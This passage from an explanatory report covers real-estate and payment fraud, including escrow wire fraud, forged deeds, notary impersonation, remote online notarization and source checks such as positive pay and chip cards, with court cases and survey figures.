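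When the buyer deposits money, the likely fake is a bank confirmation. ALTA's *Warning* (2016) describes a Southern California escrow company that received an email, apparently from a lender, confirming two transfers totalling $650,000. The company paid out the same amount, but the lender's money had never arrived. The company recovered one payment, and a consumer lost $133,000 on the other. Escrow agents can prevent this by paying out only on the condition that their own bank shows the money as received.

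Some deposit frauds don't require forged documents. FNF describes a plan in which a fake buyer and seller opened an escrow and got an outsider to deposit $342,838. They would then have cancelled the sale and signed genuine instructions to refund the outsider's money to the buyer. An agent can prevent this by returning a deposit only to whoever sent it, unless that person consents in writing to paying someone else.

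The title search comes next, and a forged deed or a seller who owns nothing could get through it. The agent should hold the money until the seller's name matches the record and an insurer commits to insuring the buyer's ownership. Agents sometimes ignore a mismatch. In *Silverlake Park, LLC v. Stewart Title Guaranty Company* (2025), title documents showed that the supposed seller of 17 hotels was not the recorded owner of 16 of them. The escrow officer, who had more than 50 years' experience, did not follow up and released over $13 million.

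An impostor with a false identity card can sign the deed or mortgage as the owner. The usual condition for releasing the money is a notary's certificate. A stronger one is a letter or call to the real owner, using contact details the signer didn't supply. In *Maxfield v. Martin*, someone used a woman's land in Scottsdale, Arizona, to secure a $215,000 loan without her knowledge. The Arizona Court of Appeals held that the escrow agent owed her a duty even though she had taken no part in the deal. Arizona escrow agents must make reasonable efforts to establish who the named parties are.

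Before recording the deed, the agent has to clear the seller's old mortgage. A seller could present a forged letter saying the debt is paid, so the agent should get the balance directly from the lender. The agent should also check the public record again in case someone has filed a new claim since the title search.

The escrow agent can pay the seller once the county office has recorded the deed. The most likely forgery at this point is an email with new bank details. The agent has to confirm any change by calling the seller on a number collected at the start, before a criminal had any reason to interfere.

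### When an agent pays on forged instructions

An escrow agent must follow the parties' instructions strictly, but that doesn't excuse careless payment. The judge in the Silverlake case explained that California agents have no "general duty to police the affairs" of depositors. But an agent who receives suspicious or conflicting instructions should ask questions and, if the answers don't settle the matter, hand the disputed money to a court. Unlike a title insurer, an agent doesn't promise to cover losses that careful work could not have prevented.

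A fraud against Tower Escrow, a Los Angeles company, shows how forged instructions get past written rules. The California Department of Business Oversight's *Commissioner of Business Oversight v. Tower Escrow, Inc* (2020) describes a cancelled sale in 2018, after which the company mailed the buyer a refund cheque for $16,950. An impostor posing as the buyer's real estate agent then emailed the company from a domain slightly different from the real one and asked for a bank transfer instead. The impostor also emailed the buyer, posing as a Tower Escrow employee and using a domain with an extra "r", and persuaded him to mail the cheque back. The messages each side received were consistent with what the other side was doing.

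Tower Escrow had paid impostors twice in 2017, and its manual told staff to phone clients before sending a transfer, but nobody did. Staff also missed an automatic warning about the unfamiliar sender, and told the bank that the cheque had been lost in the post. The company replaced the money from its own account within days, and the bank later recovered the transfer. The administrative judge found the staff reckless, but suspended the company's licence for only one day because it had repaid the buyer and reported the fraud promptly. The judge doubted the regulator's argument that agents should be liable for such payments regardless of fault.

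Courts can be much harder on agents. In *Mago v. Az Escrow* (2021), Mago was buying a Subway restaurant when he received emails from an impostor whose address had "rn" where the sellers' address had "m". The impostor sent payment details for an account in a name unconnected with the sellers. The agent noticed the name and asked about it by email, the impostor vouched for the account, and Mago told the agent to release the money. The Arizona Court of Appeals sent the negligence claim to a jury, which put all the fault on the agent. The trial judge cut the award from $379,000 to $79,000, and in the later appeal, *Mago v. Arizona Escrow*, the court left the jury's finding of fault in place. According to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Escrow Agent Found 100% Liable for Wire Transfer to Cybercriminal/Imposter*, the jury was free to assign no fault to the impostor.

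The agent asked only the impostor and a buyer the impostor had already fooled, both in the same email conversation. A phone call to the sellers would have exposed the fraud.

In the Silverlake case, Stewart Title followed genuine instructions from dishonest people. A family had deposited more than $13 million for a share in the hotels. The parties to the escrow secretly rewrote the deal and told Stewart Title to release the money before any closing. The escrow officer told a colleague that the arrangement was "pretty strange if you ask me", and three days later released another $3.2 million. The judge found Stewart Title negligent, but halved the damages because the family had trusted a friend to run the deal and never contacted it.

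The outcome also depends on whether the money reached the agent. ALTA's *Buyer Suffers Wire Transfer Fraud Loss, Not Escrow Company* (2023) reports a Nevada ruling against a buyer who had followed fake instructions and sent the purchase money to a criminal. Proskauer's *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (2025) describes a dispute over a $475,000 legal settlement in which the courts placed the loss on the side that sent the money because it was best able to prevent the fraud. That rule gives the payer a good reason to confirm the instructions by phone before sending money.

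### Imitating the agent

An escrow agent's conditions protect only money that the agent holds. Criminals therefore often pose as the agent and send the buyer a different account number shortly before the payment is due. The buyer's lawyer, broker and lender exchange emails about the sale, so breaking into any one of their email accounts can reveal the date, the amount and the names. The fake message then needs only a plausible sender and a few lines of text. AI can help write it and can clone a voice for a follow-up call, but Tower Escrow's impostor succeeded with misspelled domain names in 2018.

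The FBI calls this business email compromise. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025 (IC3, 2026). CyberScoop puts the losses at almost $3.05 billion, mostly sent by bank transfer, or about $123,000 per complaint. The center also received 12,368 complaints about real estate fraud. An IC3 brochure doesn't list that category among the ten costliest crimes, so its reported losses were below the $282 million for the tenth. Neither category measures escrow fraud alone, because business email compromise also covers fake supplier invoices, and real estate fraud can mean a house advertised for rent by someone who doesn't own it.

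ALTA's *Study Finds One in Four Buyers Targeted by Wire Fraud* (2026) reports a survey by CertifID, which sells protection against such fraud and so has an interest in a high figure. Being targeted is much more common than losing money. Alston & Bird reports that more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, so that count could be too high or too low.

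Speed matters after a mistaken payment. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen transfers before criminals move the money on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026). These are cases in which the team had a chance to act, so the share frozen for all victims is probably much lower. A freeze also doesn't guarantee that the victim gets everything back.

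A criminal can also invent the escrow agent. A scammer advertises a car that doesn't exist and insists on using a particular escrow website "for safety", which the scammer also runs. The buyer sends the money, sees a message that the funds are secure, and never hears from the seller again. Buyers can avoid this by choosing the agent themselves and asking a regulator whether it is licensed. California's Escrow Law covers internet escrow agents, according to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Escrow Law*. Buyers also need to get the company's web address from the regulator, because a fake site can copy a real company's name and licence number.

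Banks can compare the payee's name with the name on the account. That would catch some altered instructions, but not an account that a criminal has opened in a convincing name.

### Fifteen transfers at Arup

In the Hong Kong video-meeting fraud, an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent the $25 million in 15 transfers. Companies don't normally use an escrow agent for internal payments, but an agent would have asked what each payment was for and what had to happen before its release. The criminals supplied both the request and the apparent confirmation, so the employee had no independent condition to check.

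A second approver would have helped only by checking something outside the meeting, such as by phoning the finance chief on a number from the company directory or looking for a signed contract that required the payment. Seeing the same call or message would have exposed the approver to the same deception. Because there were 15 transfers, even a check that took a day could have limited the loss to the first few.

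### Release by code

A smart contract is a program that can hold digital money and release it when conditions written in code are met. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. In a common design, the buyer, the seller and an arbiter each have a secret key, and the program pays out when any two of them sign. The buyer and seller both sign if the sale goes well, but if they disagree, the arbiter sides with one of them and provides the second signature.

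The program can check that the right amount has arrived, that a deadline has passed, and that the required keys have been used to sign, all without relying on anyone's documents. It can also swap two digital assets in a single step, so that neither side has to go first. The fake bank confirmation that cost the Californian consumer $133,000 would fail, because the program reads the ledger itself. An operator could steal the deposits, as AlphaBay's buyers feared, only if the code let the operator withdraw them.

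But the program can't check whether a parcel arrived, a house has a leaking roof, or the county has recorded a deed. Someone has to report those facts, and the report can be false. Blockchain developers call this reporting service an oracle, and it does much of an escrow agent's job. If a county recorded land on the same ledger, the program could check the transfer directly, but the county would still have to establish that the person using the key was the owner.

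A valid signature proves that someone used the key, but that could have been a thief or an owner who was tricked into signing. Tower Escrow's bank could recall its transfer, but a blockchain payment is usually final once the ledger records it, unless the code allows a delay or refund.

In a dispute, the arbiter may also have to judge whether evidence is real, such as a buyer's photograph of a smashed phone. Untrained viewers in the experiment by Tan and colleagues often misjudged whether pictures were real. The arbiter can avoid that judgement by asking for the phone back before refunding the buyer.

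## Notaries and impersonated owners, 1990s to 2026

An escrow agent who pays for a house relies on someone else to confirm that the person who signed the deed owns it. In an American sale, that is usually a notary, and a county office will rarely file a deed without the notary's certificate. How much the certificate proves depends on what the notary did before signing it.

### Two professions with one name

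An American notary public usually checks a signer's identity by looking at an identity card, and doesn't vouch for the contents of the document. The National Notary Association's *Everything a California Notary should know about thumbprints* (2009) tells notaries to look for signs that a document concerns land, such as a parcel number, but not to read the whole document. California's official handbook, which the association quotes, bars notaries from drafting or choosing legal documents for people, or advising on them.

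The civil-law notary is a lawyer. According to Malavet's *Counsel for the Situation* (1996), the notary's defining duties are to draft the document, keep the original, issue certified copies and advise everyone in the deal impartially. The state gives notaries the exclusive power to do this for certain kinds of deal. Dishonest people in the United States exploit the shared name, and Malavet describes immigrants who paid a "notario público" for legal help that an American notary may not give.

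Training differs just as much. A full-time German notary has passed two state law examinations and has normally spent at least three years as a trainee notary. California requires a six-hour course, an exam and a background check. Virginia requires no training or test, according to the *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* that Jones, Raymond and colleagues (2025) wrote for the state's legislature.

Notaries' liability also varies by jurisdiction. Many American states require notaries to buy a bond that compensates people harmed by their misconduct, and the notary must then repay any payout. The bond is $15,000 in California, $10,000 in Texas and $7,500 in Florida. The average fraud or forgery claim in Milliman's first study cost title insurers $143,518, about ten times California's bond. Virginia requires no bond, and Jones and colleagues include one among their 25 recommendations. German notaries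 must carry insurance of at least 500,000 euros per claim.

The civil-law notary's extra work helps prevent or expose several kinds of fraud. A German notary has to consult the land register before recording a house sale, and keeps the original document, so comparing the two would reveal any changes a party later makes to their copy. But the notary still has to decide whether the person in the room is the owner, often by comparing a face with an identity card, as an American notary would. An impostor with a very convincing card could fool either notary.

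Comparing national fraud rates wouldn't show how much civil-law notaries do to prevent fraud. Germany also registers title, while most American counties only record deeds, so a lower German rate could come from the register instead. The American rate is also poorly known. ALTA reported in November 2026 that a Senate spending proposal would direct the FBI to give deed fraud and seller impersonation their own section in its yearly internet crime report.

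### Thumbprints in Los Angeles

From 1993, anyone signing over property in Los Angeles County had to leave a right thumbprint in the notary's journal. The print is meant to make an impostor leave evidence behind. With nothing to compare it to, the notary can't use it to identify the signer.

Police and notaries were enthusiastic about the trial. An Inglewood detective told the Roanoke Times (1995) that he used to get 10 to 15 complaints a month about stolen homes and now hardly got any. The National Notary Association's *The Notary Journal* says the trial was so successful that California extended the rule to the whole state from January 1996, but it gives no figures. The association's *The Growing Real Estate Fraud Problem in Florida* credits the trial with a "tremendous effect".

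The second half of the same trial provides better evidence, and its results are less favourable. From February 1994 the county mailed a postcard to the last recorded owner whenever someone recorded a deed. The county sent 372,571 postcards over ten months, according to the Roanoke Times. About 50,000 owners returned a questionnaire, and 3,433 of them said they had neither authorised nor known about the transfer. County investigators followed up 100 of these and found 22 were outright victims of fraud.

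If those 100 were typical, the postcards uncovered about 755 frauds, or 1 for every 490 deeds, more than a year after the thumbprint rule took effect. The true number could be higher, since most owners didn't reply. Thumbprints couldn't have prevented all of these frauds, since some victims were probably owners who were tricked into signing and whose thumbprints would be genuine. The Los Angeles Times' *Program Targets Rise in Deed Forgeries in L.A. County* also warned before the trial began that the rule would not deter forgers who stole a notary's stamp or had a false one made.

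One detective's experience is therefore weak evidence about the county as a whole. Other things were also changing. House prices in Los Angeles fell in the early 1990s, which left less to steal, and the district attorney set up a property fraud unit in 1994.

California kept the thumbprints but dropped the postcard notices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bill Extends Life of D.A.’s Unit Targeting Realty Fraud* (1995), a $7 fee per deed paid for the notices, and the California Association of Realtors opposed the fee as another cost for buyers. Its spokesman argued that thumbprints deterred criminals more than the notices did.

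The cost argument looks weak. On the estimate above, $7 for each of the 372,571 deeds comes to about $2.6 million, or roughly $3,500 per fraud uncovered. The district attorney had counted 1,151 people who lost $131 million to property fraud between July 1990 and November 1992, about $114,000 each. The postcards arrived after the forged deed was on file, so they could not prevent every loss. But a prosecutor said many owners had previously taken almost a year to find out, which gave the forger time to borrow against the house.

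Thumbprints in notary journals have helped convict people. In one case described by the National Notary Association (2013), San Francisco lawyer David Replogle twice impersonated a murder victim to get powers of attorney notarized, leaving his print in the notary's journal both times. The Riverside County district attorney's office called the print the most important physical evidence linking him to the murder, and he received a life sentence. The notary's identity check had missed the impersonation, so the print was useful only afterwards, as evidence.

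Cook County, which includes Chicago, tried a stricter version from June 2009, described in the National Notary Association's *IL Senate Bill 546*. For most home sales, the notary had to fill in a separate record with the signer's address, the evidence of identity and a thumbprint. Within 14 days, the notary had to give it to the title company, bank or lawyer employing them, or otherwise to the county recorder, who kept it for seven years. A crooked notary could therefore no longer quietly lose the page, as was possible with California's journals. However, the law required no training, although any of the state's almost 200,000 notaries might have to follow it.

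Illinois planned a four-year trial and later extended it. The requirement ended on 1 July 2018. Stewart's *2008 Amendment to Illinois Notary Act, Public Act 95-988* (2009), a bulletin the company later updated, notes that legislators had not renewed it. The association's summary of the law mentions no duty to count frauds before and after. Without such a count, we can't tell from the trial or its end whether the records worked.

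From 2023 to mid-2024, Lee County, Florida, asked people filing deeds to supply government identification. The Cape Coral Breeze reports that this led to two criminal and two civil cases out of 95,000 deeds, or about 1 in 24,000. Kevin Karnes, the county clerk, said the sample was too small to draw conclusions from. The rate of attempts was probably higher, because a clerk who sees a convincing fake licence has no reason to open a case.

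### Perth, and who pays in England

In 2010 fraudsters sold a house in Perth, Western Australia, for A$485,000 while its owner, Roger Mildenhall, was living in South Africa. The fraudsters were abroad when they dealt with the local professionals. Mildenhall found out in time to stop the sale of a second property.

Australian land registries later adopted a national identity standard for property deals. Under it, lawyers and conveyancers count as having taken reasonable steps to identify a client if they or their agent meet the client in person and compare the client's face with original documents such as a passport and driving licence. This makes it much harder for a gang to sell an Australian house entirely by email, because someone has to turn up and risk arrest. It is hard to measure how much fraud the rules prevented, because Perth had only a handful of known cases before them and several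 quiet years afterwards could easily be chance.

England instead made the professionals pay. In 2014 an impostor sold an empty London house to Dreamvar, a small property company, for £1.1 million. Dreamvar's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, sent the money to the impostor's solicitors, who passed it on. The High Court found that Mishcon had not been negligent but was still liable, because it held the money on trust and could release it only for a genuine sale. The court declined to excuse the firm, partly because Mishcon had insurance and the loss would have been disastrous for Dreamvar. In *Dreamvar (UK) Ltd v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld this and held the impostor's solicitors liable too.

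Unlike the American rule for escrow agents, the English rule applies even to careful firms. This is hard on the buyer's solicitors, who never meet the seller. But the seller's solicitors are the only people in the chain who deal directly with the impostor, and after the ruling they could no longer assume that someone else would bear the loss.

The ruling may have contributed to the fall in HM Land Registry's forgery payments since 2017, but some of the cost may have moved to solicitors' insurers. The registry also published a digital identity standard in 2021, and promises not to pursue conveyancers over a fraud if they followed it. The standard includes reading the chip in the client's passport. The issuing government has digitally signed the data on that chip, so an impostor can't pass the check with just a perfect picture of a passport.

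### Remote online notarization

American states began allowing notarization by video in 2012, and Florida followed in January 2020. Details vary, but a session under Florida's law goes roughly as follows.

1. The signer photographs an identity document, and software examines the picture for security features and inconsistencies. This is credential analysis.
2. The signer answers at least five multiple-choice questions drawn from public and commercial records, such as a past address or a car loan. They have two minutes and must get 80% right.
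3. The signer joins a live video call, where the notary compares their face with the document and asks them to confirm what they are signing.
4. Both of them sign electronically. The notary attaches a digital certificate that seals the file, so that any later change to it will show.
5. The notary or a storage company keeps the recording of the call for ten years.

AI weakens the first and third steps most. Credential analysis is a form of detection that works from a photograph, and OnlyFake sold its documents as photographs. The notary on the call also judges an image, which a live face swap can fake.

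Stolen data weakens identity questions more than AI does. In *Seller impersonation fraud attempts have more than doubled since 2024*, Baynes (2026) reports that 70% of title professionals in a 2026 survey said impersonators obtained owners' birth dates, and 55% said the same of Social Security numbers. Someone who has bought such data can probably also answer questions about old addresses, and AI could help them search it within two minutes. Yet 86% of respondents cited such questions as a way to prevent fraud, up 24 percentage points from 2024.

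The seal doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of an image. A forger can copy an ink stamp from a picture but needs the notary's secret key to forge a sealed file. Proof (2024), a remote notarization company with a commercial interest in the claim, argues on this basis that the technology could prevent criminals from imitating notaries. The argument is sound within limits, but the seal is equally valid when the notary has certified an impostor, and it is lost when the file is printed. Jones and colleagues recommend that Virginia require people to record and keep these documents in digital form, which would let a clerk check the seal.

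If the real owner denies having signed, investigators can use the recording to see who did, or at least the face and voice the impostor used, and compare the session with others. The recording is also evidence against a genuine signer who later claims to have been somewhere else. Like a thumbprint on paper, it helps after the event, but it identifies an impostor less reliably than a print left by someone in the room, because a face swap records somebody else's face. Recording is probably most useful against a forger who invents a remote notarization, because the forger can't produce the session and the company that supposedly hosted it can say that it never took place.

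In ALTA's 2024 survey of title companies, 7% of respondents said it was at least somewhat common for a fraudster to pass the checks in a remote notarization, while 26% said the same of fooling a notary in person with a fake identity card. The survey didn't measure how often each method failed, so the gap may reflect the extra steps in remote notarization, the larger number of in-person signings, or both.

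Some civil-law countries link online notarization to government electronic identity. Since August 2022, people have been able to found a German limited company by video call with a notary. The founder holds an identity card against a phone, which reads the chip, and enters a PIN. The notary also receives the official photograph stored on the chip and compares it with the person on the call. A fraudster therefore needs the victim's card and PIN as well as a face swap, though a relative or carer could still manage this. Germany still requires an in-person appearance before the notary for house sales, while Estonia has let people complete most notarial business online since 2020, including property sales.

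### What the title company surveys measured

In May 2024 ALTA surveyed title companies about seller impersonation, fraud in which someone poses as a property's owner to sell it. ALTA (2024) received 783 responses and found that 28% of companies had faced at least one attempt in 2023, and 19% had faced at least one in April 2024 alone. Of the companies that faced attempts in 2023, 16% paid related claims.

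ALTA surveyed firms again in spring 2026 and received 245 responses (ALTA, 2026). Of these firms, 59% reported encountering an impersonation attempt in the previous calendar year, and 45% in the previous month. A quarter of the firms that encountered attempts also reported a paid claim.

The rise is too large to be due to chance in a smaller sample, but it could partly reflect who answered. In its survey invitation, ALTA (2026) told title professionals that the fraud "is here, it is growing" and asked them to help measure the threat. People who had just dealt with an impostor were more likely to spend ten minutes on the survey. CertifID, a fraud-prevention company, sponsored it. The survey was anonymous and open to all title professionals, so several people from one firm may have answered.

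At most about 219 respondents reported an attempt in the first survey, and about 145 did in the second. The number who reported none fell much further, from roughly 560 to 100. If companies with nothing to report mostly didn't respond the second time, the percentage could have doubled without any increase in fraud. Other evidence, such as new state laws, suggests that people are at least more worried about fraud, but the two surveys alone can't establish how much it rose.

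The share of companies that met a fraud attempt also differs from the share of sales that involved one. If a typical company closes 50 sales a month and 59% of companies met exactly one attempt in a year, about 1 sale in 1,000 would have involved an attempt. At 28%, the figure would be about 1 in 2,100. The real rates would be somewhat higher, because some companies met several attempts. Even so, fraud would be rare enough that most sellers a cautious company questions would be genuine.

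In 2024, 43% of surveyed companies that had encountered attempts to impersonate owners said fake notary credentials were at least somewhat common in those attempts. 31% said the same of real credentials used without the notary's consent, and 22% said it was at least somewhat common for the notary to be in on the crime. These percentages are shares of companies, not of attempts.

The National Notary Association's *Counterfeit Credibility* (2024) explains that criminals who impersonate a real notary can copy the stamp from any deed that a county has put online, or find the notary's commission details in a public database, which 44 states and other jurisdictions offer. A title company that looks the notary up in that database will find a valid commission, which confirms that the notary exists but not that the notary signed the deed. Philadelphia's records department offers a better check by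 alerting enrolled notaries when someone records a document bearing their name and seal.

Innocent notaries can also end up in court. The association says a notary's insurer typically pays at least four figures for a lawyer to present an affidavit and ask for the case to be dropped. Most notaries have no such insurance. A notary with a complete journal can show that it contains no entry for the deed.

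In 2024, 46% of companies said it was at least somewhat common to catch a fraud attempt before closing, and 26% said the same of catching one afterward. The most common warning signs were a cash sale (88%), a seller who wanted to sign by post with their own notary (86%), a property with no mortgage (84%) and a seller who would not meet or take calls (83%). Many honest sales have these features, but together they fit a seller who is avoiding anyone who might check their identity.

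In 2026, firms reported using an average of 5.3 tools that they considered helpful. According to Baynes, 92% cited identity verification systems, 90% contacting the seller, 88% using an approved notary and 76% requiring an in-person closing. These are opinions, as nobody tested the tools against known fraudsters. Using five tools also gives less protection than it seems to if most of them rely on the same stolen information, because an impostor who has the owner's licence number, birth date and photograph can get past several at once.

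Vacant land was the most frequent target in both ALTA surveys, with 85% of companies calling it at least somewhat common in 2024 and 82% citing it in 2026. In the *2025 Deed & Title Fraud Survey* (Christopherson, 2025), Realtors' officials described the most recent case they knew of. Of these cases, 62% involved vacant land and 12% involved owner-occupied property, though the sample was small. Baynes reports that the share of title professionals citing primary residences rose from 12% to 25% between the two ALTA surveys. Nearly 60% also called deepfakes at least somewhat common, but the survey did not count incidents.

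### Graceland's borrowed notary

Elvis Presley's family nearly lost Graceland, his Memphis home, in 2024, when a company calling itself Naussany Investments announced a foreclosure auction of the house. The company claimed that his daughter, Lisa Marie Presley, had pledged it as security for a loan before she died. The papers were dated May 2018 and bore the copied name of Kimberly Philbrick, a real Florida notary.

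The forgers used a notary's certificate that was too recent for the deed's date. It offered a choice between "physical presence" and "online notarization", which Florida did not authorise until 2020 (National Notary Association, 2024). Justinian's rule about official paper headings made backdated deeds easier to expose through the same kind of mistake. But someone has to notice the mistake, and a more careful forger would have copied a certificate from 2018.

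The family's lawyers also sent a private investigator to find Philbrick, according to Good Morning America, and she swore that she had never met Lisa Marie Presley or notarized anything for her. Fortune (2024) reports that the judge relied on her statement when he halted the sale the day before the auction. Philbrick would have given the same answer even if the signatures had been better and the wording correct.

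The Justice Department says Lisa Findley, a Missouri woman, threatened to auction Graceland unless the family paid to settle the claim. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and a judge sentenced her to four years and nine months in prison, according to CBS News' *Woman who tried to sell Elvis Presley's Graceland sentenced*. The planned sale was a private foreclosure, which needs no advance approval from a judge, so the papers got their first serious check only because the family sued. A family with less money might not have hired an investigator in time.

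### A seller on a looped video

In 2024 someone offered a broker a vacant lot in Hallandale Beach, Florida, and wanted to communicate by text because she was deaf. The broker asked for two forms of identification and thought they matched the property records. A young first-time buyer offered $52,000 in cash, and the seller accepted, according to television reporter Heather Walker.

Lauren Albrecht, who runs the title company Florida Title and Trust, noticed that the seller's driving licence came from West Virginia, but the county had been sending the lot's tax bills to Nassau in the Bahamas since 1978. She asked for a video call with the owner, which she calls a proof of life. In Matter (2024), *‘It shocked me’*, she says that impostors generally disappear when she asks for one.

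In NBC Miami's *‘It is not real’*, Albrecht describes a woman who eventually appeared on camera, sitting in a room. She resembled the photographs on the documents but did not respond when Albrecht asked her to raise a hand. Albrecht concluded that the video was a loop. The photograph on the identification turned out to be of a woman missing from California since 2018. The real owner had died, and a niece was paying the taxes.

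News reports called the video AI-generated. The trick was crude however the video was made, but Albrecht doubted that every title company would have caught it, since a seller who can't hear has an excuse for not reacting. Someone using a live face swap could have raised a hand, but the tax address would still have been in Nassau, a discrepancy that was in the records before the video call.

### One vacant lot, check by check

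In a hypothetical case, an impostor searches online records and finds an empty lot worth 100,000, with no mortgage and an owner in another state. The impostor buys the owner's birth date and licence number, makes pictures of a licence, and offers the lot for 80,000 in cash. The impostor then sends the title company a deed that appears to carry a notary's stamp. The table shows the possible results of each check.

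| Check | What the impostor does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent asks for identification | Sends pictures of the fake licence | Often passes |
| Title search | Nothing, because the real owner's title is clean | Passes |
| Mortgage lender's checks | Accepts only cash | Never happens |
| Identity software and personal questions | Uses the fake picture and stolen data | May pass |
| Video call | Uses a live face swap | May pass |
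| Notary's commission lookup | Copies a real notary's stamp | Passes |
| Title company picks the notary | Must appear, or find an excuse | Stops some impostors |
| Letter to the owner's address on record | Has no control over the post | Usually exposes the fraud, if the owner replies |
| County recording | Submits a deed that looks complete | Passes |
| Alert to the owner after recording | Already has the money | Too late for the buyer |

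Jones and colleagues note that in most sales the first identity check comes at closing. By then the agent, buyer and title company all want the sale to go through, and each may assume that someone else has met the seller. Checking earlier would cost the same and give the owner more time.

In an advisory on vacant property, ALTA tells title companies never to let the seller arrange the notary. If the company sends its own notary, the easiest forgery, a copied stamp, no longer works. The impostor has to fool the notary in person with a physical ID card, which is harder than sending a photograph, but many impostors could still hire someone to do it.

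County offices are unlikely to stop a forged deed. Virginia's clerks must record a document that appears to have the right information, signatures and notarization, even if they suspect forgery. ALTA and AARP's *What is Deed Fraud?* says that officials in many places have to file obviously fraudulent documents, and suggests that they report these to the police. *More deed theft laws pass, but most states are still lagging* (Martinez, 2026) counted three more states that passed title fraud laws in the second quarter of 2026, while over two dozen were still considering reforms or had no relevant statute.

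Like Iowa's title programme, the company writes to the owner at the address in the county records, saying that someone is selling the lot and asking the owner to call. In Hallandale Beach, such a letter might have reached the niece who was paying the taxes. Jones and colleagues recommend requiring estate agents to check the tax records and then send such a letter before any buyer spends money.

Letters can also fail because the address is years out of date, the owner is dead, or an impostor has rushed the sale through before the letter arrives. An owner's silence is a poor sign of consent, as only about 13% of the Los Angeles owners who received a postcard returned the questionnaire. A company could instead put a code in the letter and refuse to close until the seller reads it back. An impostor would then need access to the owner's post, but honest sellers with an old address on file would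 have to wait while the company found another way to reach them.

An impostor could also ask the tax office to change the owner's address before the letter is sent, and so receive it. Jones and colleagues propose that Virginia's treasurers note the date of every address change in the public record. A title company that saw a change made three weeks before the sale could then write to the old address as well.

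## Checking with the source in payments, certificates and trade, 1762 to 2026

A title company that writes to a property's owner may wait weeks for an answer, while a bank can ask another bank a similar question and hear back before the customer presses "pay". Banks also count fraud more carefully than land offices do, so payments offer better evidence of what happens when institutions check with the source or change who pays for a successful forgery.

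### A forged bill in 1762

Eighteenth-century merchants often paid one another with bills of exchange, which were written orders telling someone to pay a sum of money. A bill could pass through several hands before the last holder collected. Quimbee's *Price v. Neal* describes how a forger named Lee signed Sutton's name on two bills addressed to Price. Price paid the first to Neal. Price wrote his acceptance on the second, which bound him to pay it, and it later reached Neal, who collected the money from Price's bankers. Lee was hanged, and Price sued Neal for the money after learning that Sutton had signed neither bill.

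Price lost. Neal's lawyer argued that, before paying, Price should have found out whether Sutton had really drawn the bill. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, agreed that "whatever neglect there was" lay on Price's side, according to Chest of Books' *The Negligence Theory*, a chapter of a treatise on restitution. Price could have compared the signature with Sutton's letters or written to ask him. Neal had much less chance to do either, and for the second bill he could also rely on Price's written acceptance.

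The rule covers only the signature of the person who wrote the order. In an American opinion that Syfert reproduces, the court explained that someone who accepts a bill vouches for that signature but not for later holders' endorsements. A holder can't collect if one of those endorsements is forged. Each party therefore answers for the signature it has the best chance of checking.

### Matching cheques to a list

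A cheque is the same kind of order, addressed to a bank. An American bank that pays a cheque on which the customer's signature was forged still usually can't recover the money from an honest person who received it. Studying signatures and looking for the paper's watermarks and microprinting are both forms of detection.

Positive pay replaces this with a source check. A company sends its bank a list of the cheques it has issued, and the bank compares each cheque presented for payment with the list. The Wisconsin Bankers Association's *How Positive Pay Helps Fight Check Fraud* explains that the bank matches the account number, cheque number and amount, and sometimes the payee's name. If anything differs, the bank holds the payment until the company decides whether to pay. Because the signature isn't part of the comparison, the check stops even a perfect forgery of a cheque the company never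 wrote, and it doesn't hold up a genuine cheque with an untidy signature. Companies that can't produce a list can use reverse positive pay, in which the bank sends them each morning's cheques to approve.

If the list leaves out payees' names, a thief can change the name on a stolen genuine cheque and the cheque will still match the list. The comparison also comes late, because the thief deposits the cheque at one bank while the list is held at another, which receives the cheque only during clearing. Mitek's *Key findings from the ASC X9 Check Fraud Industry Forum report* describes calls to make the comparison closer to the time of deposit. Mitek sells cheque-fraud detection, so it has an interest in the idea.

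There is little evidence of positive pay's overall effect. Regions Bank's *Positive Pay* cites a 2026 Federal Reserve survey in which cheques accounted for 30% of the fraud losses that financial institutions reported. Positive pay has clearly not ended cheque fraud, but most individuals don't send their bank a list of the cheques they write, so the figure doesn't show how well positive pay protects the companies that do.

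### Chip cards and the party that hadn't upgraded

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip produces new data for each payment, so copying the data from one doesn't help a counterfeiter make the next. Because the card's issuer can verify that data, the shop doesn't have to judge whether the card looks genuine.

Shops had little reason to buy chip readers while card issuers bore the loss from counterfeits. From October 2015, American card networks made a shop without a chip reader liable when someone used a counterfeit of a chip card there, but did not require shops to buy readers (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The United Kingdom had made a similar change in 2005. EMV, the chip standard, stands for Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

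British losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, when they made up less than 1% of card fraud, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The report attributes the decline, which began in 2008, to the adoption of chips in Britain and then abroad. Counterfeiters still use copies of British cards in countries that haven't fully adopted chips, so a British cardholder's protection depends partly on whether foreign shops use chip readers.

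The American figures are less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the switch to chips did not lower the counterfeit fraud rate for debit cards on networks that handle authorisation and settlement as separate messages. Fraud with lost or stolen cards rose. Issuers lost less than before, while merchants and cardholders lost more. American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals could still copy them. The earlier study by Hayashi and colleagues found that merchants' higher losses on magnetic-stripe sales came mainly from the new liability rule, because total fraud on those sales had not risen.

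American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that chips cut American counterfeit fraud dramatically. That could be true of some cards and shops even if it isn't true of the debit payments Hayashi studied. But changing who pays for fraud reduces it only if someone installs the check as a result, and it works poorly if the old, copyable payment method stays available.

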